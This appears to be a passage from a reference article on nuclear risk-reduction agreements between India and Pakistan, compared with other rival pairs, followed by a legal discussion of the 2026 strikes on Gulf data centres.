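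The agreement does not cover accidents at civilian reactors, which could also spread contamination across the border. It provides for no inspections and does not require either side to report an accident's causes. Each side promises to maintain and improve its own safeguards only "as it deems necessary".

*Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* (Mishra and Ahmed 2014), a joint study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, describes the main fear behind the agreement, that one side might mistake the accidental detonation of a weapon for a deliberate attack. After such a detonation, a government would have strong reason to notify the other side, since silence could bring retaliation. It would have less reason to report a smaller accident. A notice could reveal where a country keeps its warheads, or that it had already fitted one to a missile. If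 the other side has no means of detecting the accident, secrecy will usually look safer. The duty to report is therefore most credible for accidents too large to hide, which are also the most dangerous.

### Is the agreement still in force?

Under Article 8, the accidents agreement lasts five years and the two governments must agree to each extension, whereas the missile agreement renews automatically. Either government may also withdraw from the accidents agreement on six months' notice.

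India and Pakistan have publicly extended their nuclear accidents agreement twice. Officials recommended the first extension at their sixth round of nuclear talks in December 2011, and it took effect on 21 February 2012, Dawn reported. The talks had stopped by the time of the second extension, so it had to be arranged without them. Pakistan proposed it a few weeks before the deadline, and India accepted in a diplomatic note, according to Dawn. The existing term ran to 20 February 2017, according to the Indian High Commission in Islamabad, and the extension was announced the next day. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) gives the new term as 2017–2022.

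Neither government is known to have announced an extension in 2022. The Stimson Center's memo treats the agreement as current two years later but does not discuss the expiry date. The *MEA Annual Report 2022*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, covers relations with Pakistan without mentioning a renewal. That omission proves little, because the same pages also leave out the yearly exchange of nuclear lists, which certainly took place.

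The public record therefore does not establish whether the agreement is in force in 2026. Both governments publicised the earlier extensions, so their silence is some reason to suspect that it lapsed. But a renewal takes little effort, as the exchange of notes in 2017 showed, and a government that wanted to end the agreement could have gained some political credit at home by announcing it. If the two governments did renew it in 2022, the current term will end on 20 February 2027 and they will need to agree again.

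### The BrahMos launch of 9 March 2022

Seventeen days after the 2017 extension ran out, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. Pakistan's air defence operators detected it over India at 6.43 pm Pakistan time. According to Pakistan's military, the missile first flew within India, then turned towards Pakistan. It covered about 124 kilometres of Pakistani airspace at roughly 40,000 feet, where airliners fly, and at up to three times the speed of sound. The missile crashed at 6.50 near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab province. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, but it damaged some property.

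The Stimson Center's memo quotes Christopher Clary describing the accident as the first time one nuclear power had inadvertently launched a cruise or ballistic missile onto another's territory. Pakistan did not fire back. Its officers had seven minutes from detection to impact, and the missile was still over India for about half that time.

India did not explain the launch that night. Pakistan's military described the flight at a press conference on 10 March, and India's defence ministry acknowledged it on 11 March, about two days after the event. The ministry expressed regret, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and announced a court of inquiry. Pakistan called for a joint investigation. Its questions included why India had not informed it at once and whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism.

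India investigated alone, and on 23 August 2022 its air force announced that three officers had departed from standard operating procedures and that the government had dismissed them. Pakistan called this inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation. The findings also fitted badly with India's first explanation, which had mentioned a malfunction but not human error. Although governments may wait to report an accident because early reports are often wrong, India could have told Pakistan within minutes that the launch was unintended, without knowing the cause.

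The 2005 agreement did not oblige it to do so, because the agreement covers only planned flight tests of ballistic missiles. Its rules on launch sites, impact areas and flight paths apply only to scheduled tests.

The 2007 agreement comes closer to covering this case, because it deals with accidents and requires immediate notice. If it was still in force, Pakistan could have argued that a missile flying towards a nuclear-armed state creates a risk of nuclear war whatever it carries, and plainly has a "security implication". But Article 2 covers only accidents "relating to nuclear weapons". India presents the BrahMos as a conventional missile, and this one had no warhead, so on the ordinary meaning of those words the accident fell outside Article 2. The more specific duties in Article 3 apply only to accidents that Article 2 describes, so they did not apply either.

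The Lahore memorandum fits the BrahMos case better than either agreement that followed from it. Its third commitment required immediate notice of "any" accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could create a risk of fallout or of nuclear war. The clause opens with a promise about nuclear weapons, but it does not say that the incident must involve one. India sent the BrahMos across the border by accident, and Pakistan had no explanation for it. India clearly failed to meet this commitment when it stayed silent for two days. It could reply that the memorandum was a political document and that the 2007 agreement had since defined the duty more precisely. If so, the negotiators lost something useful when they replaced "incident" with "accident relating to nuclear weapons".

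The change matters because the launching country knows what its missile carries, while the country under the flight path sees a fast object on radar and cannot tell whether it has a nuclear warhead, a conventional one or none. A duty to report that depends on the warhead can therefore leave the second country without an explanation when it most needs one. Basing the duty on the missile's course would avoid this problem, because both countries can observe a border crossing.

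The 1991 airspace agreement already requires an air force to explain any accidental crossing by its aircraft. The governments could extend that requirement to missiles and drones without mentioning nuclear weapons, which would avoid the objection India has raised to giving notice of cruise missile tests.

India could have telephoned Pakistan on either of the two existing hotlines named in the 2007 agreement. The Stimson Center's memo calls the Indian foreign secretary's failure to call his counterpart a missed opportunity to rebut the suspicion that India had fired on purpose. It also notes that the accident happened in peacetime. On the night of 9 May 2025, when Indian cruise missiles were hitting Pakistani air bases, nobody in Pakistan would have believed that one of them had been fired by mistake.

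### Pakistan's wider proposals and India's refusals

Pakistan has long wanted much more than notices and reports. According to an opinion article in The News International, it proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia in 1974, mutual inspection of nuclear facilities in 1979, talks on an acceptable ratio between the two countries' conventional forces in 1981, and a bilateral test ban in 1987.

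After the 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan combined many of these ideas in a proposal for a Strategic Restraint Regime. Dawn (2025) summarises its aims as nuclear restraint, prevention of a missile race and risk reduction. Pakistani officials have also linked the proposal to a balance of conventional forces and to settling disputes, especially Kashmir. The Lahore memorandum commits the two sides to consult on doctrines and develop CBMs, but it places no restraint on the size or deployment of either arsenal. Its text does not support the claim in The News International's article that it included a proposal for a nuclear restraint regime.

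India has refused, chiefly because it regards China as its main threat. Its longer-range missiles and much of its army exist to deter China, which has a larger arsenal and economy. If India accepted limits that made sense against Pakistan, it would have fewer forces to use against China, which would have accepted no limits. Indian experts told Saalman and Topychkanov that China's military build-up was also an obstacle to agreements to keep nuclear weapons at low alert or to store warheads apart from missiles.

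To get around this problem, a Chinese expert in the same study proposed a restraint regime, either between India and Pakistan or between China and India, that would include a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Most of the Indian and Pakistani specialists doubted that such a promise was achievable. Pakistan would want limits on India's stronger conventional forces in return, and India says it cannot accept such limits while China remains outside.

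In 2012, Pakistan proposed that the two countries exchange information and experience on nuclear safety, exchange information on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and give each other early notice of nuclear emergencies. The early notice would have covered accidents at civilian reactors, which the 2007 agreement left out. Dawn includes these proposals among those that India dismissed because of China and its different priorities. China is a good reason to refuse ceilings on forces, but it has much less bearing on these proposals, which set no limits. The Stimson Center's memo gives a more specific reason, that India saw no need for a bilateral arrangement when IAEA conventions on nuclear safety and emergencies already provided for such exchanges.

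India had a point, because the IAEA's Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both countries belong, already requires a government to warn neighbouring countries if a reactor accident may affect them. But according to the memo, Article 9 of the convention encourages states to add bilateral arrangements, and Pakistan's offer would have been one. Its main practical benefit would have been to settle in advance which office calls which and to give officials a reason to practise.

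An Indian military expert quoted by Saalman and Topychkanov gave another reason for such refusals, arguing that both countries avoid formal agreements because of the "public glare" and recriminations that follow at home. A second notification channel offered India a modest safety benefit, and its government would have had to defend a new agreement with Pakistan only four years after the Mumbai attacks.

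Pakistan has continued to call for nuclear risk-reduction measures. On 22 April 2025, the day of the Pahalgam attack, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, told a conference in Islamabad that peace in South Asia required "reciprocal measures for nuclear risk reduction". Ali Sarwar Naqvi, director of the institute that organised the conference, warned there that AI and autonomous systems were eroding existing forms of deterrence.

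## Other regional rivals and what makes a measure last

India and Pakistan keep some of their agreements and neglect others. It is hard to tell from one pair of rivals whether this is because of the agreements or the two countries. Four other pairs allow a comparison, though Argentina and Brazil count as rivals only loosely, because their rivalry had eased before they began inspecting each other's nuclear sites.

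| Rival pair | Measures | How they fared | Was the main dispute settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and South Korea | Hotlines since 1971; military agreement of 2018 | North Korea stopped answering in 2023; the agreement collapsed in 2023–24 | No |
| India and China | Five border agreements, 1993–2013 | Deadly fighting in 2020, without firearms; new local arrangements since | No |
| Argentina and Brazil | Mutual nuclear inspection since 1991 | Still running | Largely, before inspections began |
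| Israel and Iran | None | Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026 | No |

### The two Koreas

The military agreement that the two Koreas signed on 19 September 2018 required far more than any India–Pakistan measure. It banned artillery drills and large field exercises within 5 kilometres of the Military Demarcation Line, the 1953 armistice line. It also created a buffer zone at sea and no-fly zones over land. Drones had to stay 15 kilometres from the line in the east and 10 in the west, with wider zones for fixed-wing aircraft. Each side closed 11 guard posts, and soldiers then walked across the line to check the other side's closures, a kind of verification that India and Pakistan have never tried.

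The agreement lasted about five years. *The Failure of the 9/19 Comprehensive Military Agreement* (Sukjoon Yoon, 2024) lists South Korea's complaints about the North, including drone flights near Seoul, artillery drills on the coast and a spy satellite launch. North Korea called its actions legitimate responses to American and South Korean exercises, though these took place well outside the buffer zone. After the satellite launch in November 2023, Yoon Suk-yeol's conservative government suspended the no-fly clause. North Korea then declared itself no longer bound by any of the agreement, and South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024. The satellite launch gave Seoul a reason to pull back but was not a clear breach, because the agreement has no rule on satellites. South Korean critics had long disliked the no-fly zone because their forces rely more than the North's on aircraft and drones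 to watch the border.

The Korean hotlines failed separately. The Koreas opened their first in September 1971 and eventually had about 50. *Inter-Korean Hotlines Go Cold* (Kim, 2021) reports that North Korea ignored calls in August 2021 because of an American–South Korean exercise that consisted mostly of computer simulations. *Inter-Korean military hotlines go unanswered for three days* (Ji, 2023) reports that it stopped taking the two routine daily military calls in April 2023. Those calls were more frequent than the weekly ones scheduled between the Indian and Pakistani DGMOs, so frequent use does not by itself keep a line open. Ignoring a routine call can even be a convenient way to show displeasure, because the other side notices immediately.

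Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president since June 2025, has tried to repair relations with North Korea. He stopped propaganda broadcasts at the border and, on 17 November 2025, proposed military talks, which North Korea ignored. A week later he said the North was refusing to answer calls and putting up barbed wire along the border, according to Arab News' *North, South Korea in 'very dangerous' standoff, Yonhap quotes Lee saying*.

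Drone flights from South Korea made Lee's task harder. Three civilians, an intelligence employee and two serving officers allegedly flew drones into the North four times between September 2025 and January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026* (2026). Lee expressed regret on 6 April, and Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, responded favourably the same day. The two governments communicated through public statements, without a working hotline or an agreement on reporting accidents. India was slower to explain its stray BrahMos missile in 2022, although it had two hotlines available.

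The drone flights also gave Seoul a reason to restore the no-fly zone. Its unification minister announced in February 2026 that the government would seek to bring back part of the 2018 agreement, starting with that zone (Ji's *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone* (2026)). But the American forces in South Korea did not agree, according to Financial News' *Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026). On 30 July an American drone on a training flight appeared near the border. South Korea's military apparently could not tell at first whether it came from the North, and officials told residents to take shelter. The flight plan may not have reached local South Korean units, according to The Korea Times' *U.S. military drone flies over inter-Korean border area, prompts civilian evacuation* (2026). Rivals could misread an unannounced drone flight more easily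 than allies.

On 21 September 2026, mines exploded in the Demilitarised Zone, the strip on either side of the armistice line, and injured three South Korean soldiers. The American-led United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice, blamed North Korean mines and found a violation of the armistice. North Korea denied responsibility. President Lee called the blast an "unfortunate accident" and kept his offer of dialogue open (Yi, 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*).

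On 23 October his government proposed talks to confirm where the armistice line runs, restore military communications and prevent accidental clashes. South Korea says Northern soldiers building fortifications crossed the line 50 times in 2026, and that it responded with broadcasts and warning shots. Some of the boundary markers have disappeared, so soldiers on each side act on their own understanding of where the line is, according to ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026).

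Agreeing on the line would be difficult. The armistice left 1,292 posts to mark it, and wherever a post is missing, one side would have to accept the other's account of where it stood. Nam Sung-wook, a Korea University professor, calls this "essentially a zero-sum game" in Hwang's *MDL issue requires concessions unlikely from either side* (2026). South Korea's defence minister says the mines exploded in a place that neither side disputes, so an agreed map would not have settled the argument over them. On 10 November Kim Yo Jong rejected a call from the UN secretary-general to resume dialogue (Prokerala, *North Korea rejects UN chief's call for inter-Korean dialogue after mine blast*, 2026).

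North Korea seems to refuse South Korean offers for reasons that have little to do with their wording. Pietrewicz (2026), in *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy*, writes that its leaders regard contact with the South as a threat to their rule and think Seoul can offer nothing comparable to Russian and Chinese support. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) traces the North's loss of interest to the failed American–North Korean summits of 2019. In 2018 North Korea could hope that an agreement with Seoul would help it reach one with Washington. Without that hope, the military agreement lost much of its value to the North.

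### India and China

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and still disagree about where it runs. The Line of Actual Control separates the territory each side holds, but the two armies place it differently in several areas, and both patrol the land in between.

India and China signed five agreements to manage tensions along the Line of Actual Control, their de facto border. In 1993 they promised to respect the line and keep few troops near it. The 1996 agreement barred combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the line without permission, prohibited shooting or blasting within 2 kilometres, and required notice of exercises involving more than about 5,000 troops. Under a 2005 protocol, patrols that met in disputed areas had to stop, avoid force and return to their bases. In 2012 the governments set up regular meetings between officials, and in 2013 they agreed that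 patrols should not follow each other where the line was disputed.

India and China acknowledged in their 1996 agreement that they could carry it out fully only if they agreed where the Line of Actual Control ran. They exchanged maps of the short middle sector in 2000, but the exchange stalled in 2002 over the western sector, where most of the later trouble occurred. A rule that keeps aircraft 10 kilometres from a line is of limited use if each air force draws the line in a different place. Indian and Pakistani officers drew the Line of Control together on maps in 1972, so their armies at least agree on what counts as a crossing.

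In the spring of 2020 China moved large forces to the western sector of their border, and India did the same. On the night of 15 June, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with stones, clubs and iron rods in the Galwan valley in Ladakh. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. These were the first combat deaths on the border since 1975.

Nobody fired a gun, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the Indian troops were armed but had followed the practice, based on the 1996 and 2005 agreements, of not using firearms in such confrontations. The agreements failed to prevent a large military build-up and a lethal fight, but one of their rules probably kept the death toll down. India afterwards gave its commanders more freedom to use guns. In September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots near Pangong Lake, the first shots on the border in 45 years, and each side blamed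 the other.

Russia hosted a meeting of the two foreign ministers that month. Several Russian experts consulted by Saalman and Topychkanov cited Russia's role in the crisis as a model for outside help, but Indian experts doubted that India or China would accept a formal role for other countries. The recovery came mainly through direct agreements between India and China. Between 2020 and 2022, army commanders agreed to pull back at several points and leave buffer zones that neither side would patrol. In October 2024, the governments agreed on patrolling arrangements at the last two major friction points, and in August 2025 they agreed to set up an expert group on marking out parts of the border.

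A buffer zone works even when the two sides disagree about where the line runs, because any patrol inside it breaks the rule no matter who owns the ground. But critics in India complain that its patrols can no longer reach places they visited before 2020, so India has given up access in exchange for fewer confrontations.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America for more than a century. By the 1970s each had military rulers and a nuclear programme that international inspections did not fully cover, though neither had a bomb. Their worst quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, ended with an agreement in 1979. In 1982 Brazil gave Argentina diplomatic support during the Falklands war. Argentina told Brazil before announcing in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. The two countries' presidents, by then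 civilians, later toured each other's enrichment plants.

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, that bound both to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It also created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for nuclear materials. Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine facilities, and Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian ones. They check inventories against each government's records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. A second agreement, in December 1991, brought in the IAEA, which also inspects the sites and draws its own conclusions.

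The arrangement has survived economic crises, many changes of government and some periods of cool relations between the two presidents. It has a permanent secretariat, a budget and inspectors who keep working whether or not the two leaders are on good terms. It also allows some secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and the dispute ended with procedures that kept much of the equipment covered.

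Argentina and Brazil had settled their river dispute, and their presidents had visited each other's nuclear plants, before the first inspector arrived, so inspection deepened their trust but did not create all of it. Pakistan offered India mutual inspections in 1979 without any comparable settlement, and India suspected its motives. The Argentine–Brazilian system is good evidence that neighbours can inspect each other for decades, but much weaker evidence that inspection can come before other steps to build trust in a rivalry like India and Pakistan's.

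### Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1979 and have never agreed to spare each other's nuclear sites. In June 2025 Israel bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz, facilities at Isfahan and an unfinished reactor near Arak. The United States then struck Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow. Iranian nuclear sites were attacked again in 2026, and Iran's retaliation included strikes on data centres.

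A promise not to attack would have required Israel to abandon the policy, held by successive governments, of preventing hostile states from acquiring a bomb, by force if necessary. India, whatever its reasons, had stopped short of bombing Pakistan's programme before the two countries signed their non-attack agreement in 1988. Iran would also have had to sign an agreement with a state whose legitimacy it denies. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but this secrecy does not explain the lack of an agreement, since India and Pakistan were similarly evasive when they signed theirs.

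Iran had declared its main nuclear facilities to the IAEA, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but inspection did not protect them from attack in 2025. The strikes damaged the plants and also reduced outside knowledge of what remained. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency afterwards, and the agency could no longer confirm the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

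### A model of restraint in repeated play

Two simple models help explain why these cases turned out differently. Both are illustrations made for this reference and use invented numbers, not estimates of any government's preferences.

In the repeated-play model, two rivals choose in every round whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each receives a payoff R. If both attack, each receives a lower payoff, P. A side that attacks while the other holds back receives T, which is higher than R, but only once, because after that both attack in every round. Each side values the next round at a fraction w of the present one. w is high if leaders are patient and expect the relationship to continue, and low if they fear losing office or expect war anyway.

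A side that holds back for ever collects R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A side that attacks now collects T, followed by P in every later round, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as attack when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5 if a surprise attack is worth 5, and 0.75 if it is worth 9. Leaders who weight the future at 0.7 will hold back in the first case and attack in the second. A new weapon that makes a first strike more rewarding can therefore end restraint even if neither government has become more hostile.

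The 2018 Korean agreement seems to have collapsed for a different reason. It had become less valuable to North Korea, which in the model means a fall in R. Nothing suggests that North Korea suddenly expected to gain much from a surprise attack. If R drops from 3 to 2 while T stays at 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If R drops to 1, the same as P, the threshold reaches 1, and no government that discounts the future at all will hold back. South Korea's offers will have little effect unless they give North Korea something it wants and cannot get from Russia or China.

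Israel's decision to strike Iran in 2025 fits a rise in both T and P. Earlier fighting had weakened Iran's air defences and its allies in Lebanon, so Israel had more to gain from a strike and less to fear from retaliation. With T at 9 and P at 2, the threshold is about 0.86. In Argentina and Brazil, growing trade raised the value of restraint, and inspections reduced the likely gain from secretly building a bomb because the other side would probably have found out early.

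The basic model assumes that each side always knows whether the other has attacked. Confidence-building measures exist because real rivals often do not know. Suppose that each round of restraint carries a chance q that someone mistakes an exercise or an accident for an attack, after which hostility becomes permanent. The condition then becomes

w(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At T = 5, a weight of 0.55 is enough if there are no false alarms. A 10% chance of a false alarm in each round cuts the left side to 0.495, just below the threshold, and restraint is no longer worthwhile. Missile notices and hotlines make false alarms less likely. This can make restraint worthwhile when a rivalry is close to the threshold, but it has little effect when R has fallen to P or the gain from attacking is very large.

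The model has serious limits. In it, one attack makes hostility permanent, but India and Pakistan stopped shooting after four days in May 2025 and exchanged lists of nuclear sites the next January. They also kept the ban on hitting those sites while attacking other targets, whereas the model allows only complete restraint or none. The model gives both sides the same payoffs, but in reality the side with less to gain from restraint can end it alone. It also treats each country as one decision-maker, but the people who flew drones from South Korea and the Pakistani officers who planned Kargil departed from their governments' declared policies.

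### When it pays to list a site

A government deciding whether to give a rival the location of a sensitive site faces a more specific problem. Let f be the chance that the rival's pledge not to attack will fail. Let a be the risk of attack that listing the site removes if the pledge holds, for example because the rival's pilots know to avoid it. Let e be the extra risk from disclosure if the pledge fails and the rival uses the information to aim. Listing pays if

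(1 − f)a > fe.

Suppose f is 0.2 and a is 0.05. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. If disclosure adds a risk of 0.02, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004, which is a tenth of the benefit, so listing the site is worthwhile. If disclosure adds a risk of 0.4, the expected harm is 0.08, twice the benefit, and the government should keep the site secret.

Rearranging the condition shows that listing a site is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is no higher than a/(a + e). The government can accept up to a 71% chance that the pledge will fail for the site with e = 0.02, but only about 11% for the site with e = 0.4. A large reactor visible from space resembles the first site, because the rival already knows where it is, while a hidden warhead store resembles the second.

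This fits fairly well with what outsiders know about the India–Pakistan exchange. Coarse coordinates keep e low, and a government that leaves out its most secret sites avoids the cases where e is high. Under the model, strict enforcement could also backfire. If India and Pakistan had to list every site at exact coordinates, each would stand to lose much more if the pledge failed, and might prefer to stop exchanging lists.

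For Israel and Iran, f would be close to 1. At f = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the expected benefit is 0.005, so listing a site is worthwhile only if disclosure adds a risk below about 0.006. Israeli intelligence already knew Iran's main plants well, so listing them may have added little risk (a small e), but a promise very likely to fail would have offered Iran almost nothing in return. Disclosing a site that Israel had not found would have been reckless.

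The model leaves out the benefit Argentina and Brazil wanted, which was assurance that the neighbour was not building a bomb. Neither was likely to bomb the other by 1991, so a was tiny, and a calculation based on attack risk alone would have given them little reason to open their plants. The model also treats f as fixed, though declaring sites openly might make a rival more likely to keep its promise. Governments have to guess all three quantities, and two officials with the same information could reasonably put f at 0.1 and 0.4 and reach opposite conclusions about the same site.

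### Conditions for durability

Measures last longer when each side benefits from keeping them even while relations are bad. India and Pakistan both want to avoid a missile test being mistaken for an attack, whatever else they disagree about. North Korea valued the 2018 agreement partly because it could help with a different negotiation, so its interest did not outlast that negotiation. A government that offers an unrelated reward for signing should likewise expect the measure to weaken once it has delivered the reward or the other side no longer wants the reward.

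To last, a measure must also require little military sacrifice during a crisis. Grounding surveillance drones near a hostile border weakens an army, unlike sending a list of coordinates, and becomes harder to defend each time tension rises. South Korea gave up the no-fly clause first, on the day after the satellite launch, when its commanders most wanted to see across the border.

Both sides need to recognise a breach in the same way. The India–China agreements relied on a line the two countries had not jointly drawn, and the Koreas face a similar problem where markers have vanished. Agreeing on a reference point can be as hard as agreeing on the rule, but the buffer zones in Ladakh show that rivals can sometimes choose one that doesn't depend on the disputed claim. A date or a type of missile is even easier to agree on, because neither affects territorial claims.

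Whether a measure lasts also depends on who supports it at home. South Korea's conservatives saw the 2018 agreement as the work of their liberal opponents, and its survival depended on who won the next election. In India and Pakistan, several governments of different parties and one military ruler have signed or kept nuclear measures, so no party can easily dismiss them as a rival's project. Argentina and Brazil went further and gave the routine work to a permanent agency.

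Finally, everyone whose cooperation the measure needs must accept it. South Korea cannot restore a no-fly zone on its own if American aircraft use the same airspace. China's absence has similarly limited what India will sign with Pakistan.

These conditions are drawn from a handful of cases, and several tend to appear together, so the evidence cannot show which matters most. Argentina and Brazil met nearly all of them. They had also settled their main dispute, which may explain most of their success regardless of how the agency was designed.

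### The objection that lasting measures ask little

Critics can object that if the measures that last are the ones that require little of governments, their durability may show only that governments are willing to keep promises that require no sacrifice. Toby Dalton (2016), in *What's the Future of CBMs in South Asia?*, argues that existing measures "don't really address" the competition between India and Pakistan. Both countries expand their nuclear arsenals, India works on missile defence and the conventional balance shifts, while the two governments dismiss any measure that might weaken their own deterrent. Sukjoon Yoon makes a similar complaint about the Korean agreement, which he considers more symbolic than practical because the Demilitarised Zone and the existing sea boundary already kept the two forces apart. He still thinks the agreement made the peninsula more stable.

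The objection is strongest on terrorism. Militant attacks have set off most of the recent crises, and no nuclear confidence-building measure helps prevent another attack. Dalton considers agreements that would do more, by keeping a militant attack from escalating into a conventional war. He explains that India would hesitate to promise not to answer such attacks with military force, because groups based in Pakistan could then strike with less fear of the consequences. Each government would want the other to give up its main means of pressure before talks began. India would want Pakistan to act against those groups, and Pakistan would want India to reconsider Cold Start, its plan for rapid, limited offensives, which Pakistan has built short-range nuclear weapons to deter.

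Part of the disagreement about whether the measures work is about their purpose. Dalton compares four South Asian scholars' assessments of the same record. One called the measures "fairly ineffective at reducing tensions", while another credited them with making unintended escalation less likely. Both can be right, because a measure can prevent a false alarm without making the two countries any less hostile. Dalton accepts that existing measures can help with "avoiding inadvertence", his term for avoiding a war that nobody chose.

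Small measures could still do harm if governments use them as a substitute for harder talks. A foreign ministry that sends its list each January can look responsible without discussing anything else. Years of proposals with few results have also produced what some specialists call "CBM fatigue", a phrase Saalman and Topychkanov also use. A Pakistani expert in their study spoke of "missed opportunities and violations" under the Lahore agreements. But there is little evidence that small measures displaced larger ones. Even without the list exchange, India would have had the same reasons to refuse a restraint regime.

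More ambitious measures have not done better in unsettled rivalries. The Korean agreement of 2018 placed real limits on military activity and collapsed within six years. Buses and trade across the Line of Control were meant to build goodwill, but the governments stopped them when relations worsened, which is when goodwill would have helped most. Dalton points out that American and Soviet negotiators agreed on demanding limits while their countries remained enemies. But they had years of sustained talks and ways to verify the results, which India and Pakistan lack.

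A better test of whether a measure is merely symbolic is whether anyone would act differently without it. The list exchange does poorly because nobody can point to an attack it prevented, while advance notice at least gives a radar officer a reason to wait. The clearest evidence is for the rule against firearms on the India–China border. At Galwan, soldiers had rifles available but did not fire them, even as men died during hours of hand-to-hand fighting.

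## Extending the ban on attacks to computing sites

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. A drone or its debris also came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

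AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". Each zone is a group of data centres far enough from the others that one fire or flood should not disable two zones (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The drones took two of the three UAE zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and rented processing, storage and databases failed across the region. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that the affected customers included two large banks, Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, which had intermittent failures in mobile and phone banking. Two payment firms also reported disruption, and the taxi and delivery platform Careem needed 48 hours to restore its services fully.

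Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software faults, which had caused outages worldwide. Some losses were permanent, however. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks had damaged the Bahrain sites in March and April.

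Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centres for their role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". No public evidence shows whether any army was using the three sites. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew, and suggests other motives, such as scaring investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life.

On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). The Guards later named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati firm G42, and accused American technology companies of helping to design and track assassinations. They threatened to strike a facility for every further assassination in Iran after 8 pm on 1 April (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation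 for assassinations*). About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces, like Iran, hit data centres, reportedly bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards.

### When the law of war allows an attack

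International law has no special rule for data centres, so an attacker must apply the general test for a military objective in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. An object meets the test only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, treats the test as customary law that applies to them anyway.

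A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI easily passes the first part of the test. One that only stores personnel records for civilian park rangers does not pass, even if the rangers work for an army agency. A cloud company's contract with a defence ministry is not enough to make its data centres pass, because the particular building must be serving the armed forces or about to do so.

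A computing site's protection also depends on how it is being used at the time. Just Security argues that a site does not become a target merely because engineers once trained a military model there. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar quoted by The Intercept, says a site could be a target while it is fine-tuning a model that an army is using in its operations. On that reasoning, a site can gain and lose protection within a week without any change visible from outside.

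An attacker in doubt must presume that the object is civilian. It must also check before it strikes, as Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, stresses. This makes Iran's explanation awkward. By Just Security's account, state television said the purpose was "to identify" the centres' military role, and an attacker may not bomb a building to find out what is in it. (The Intercept's paraphrase has Iran wanting to "highlight" the role, which would at least imply that Iran thought it knew.)

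When soldiers and civilians share a building, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker must still ask whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts as part of that harm. The United States and Israel hold that it does not if the building cannot be attacked in parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says it does, and that the attacker must look for a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the military user.

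Both views require the attacker to consider foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage elsewhere, for example in a hospital that loses its records system. Inconvenience does not count, so a day without banking apps would not make an attack unlawful. Abbasi (2026), a researcher at an air power institute in Islamabad, complains that the rule overlooks the harm done by outages and lost data. It does overlook much of that harm, but it covers foreseeable deaths caused by outages.

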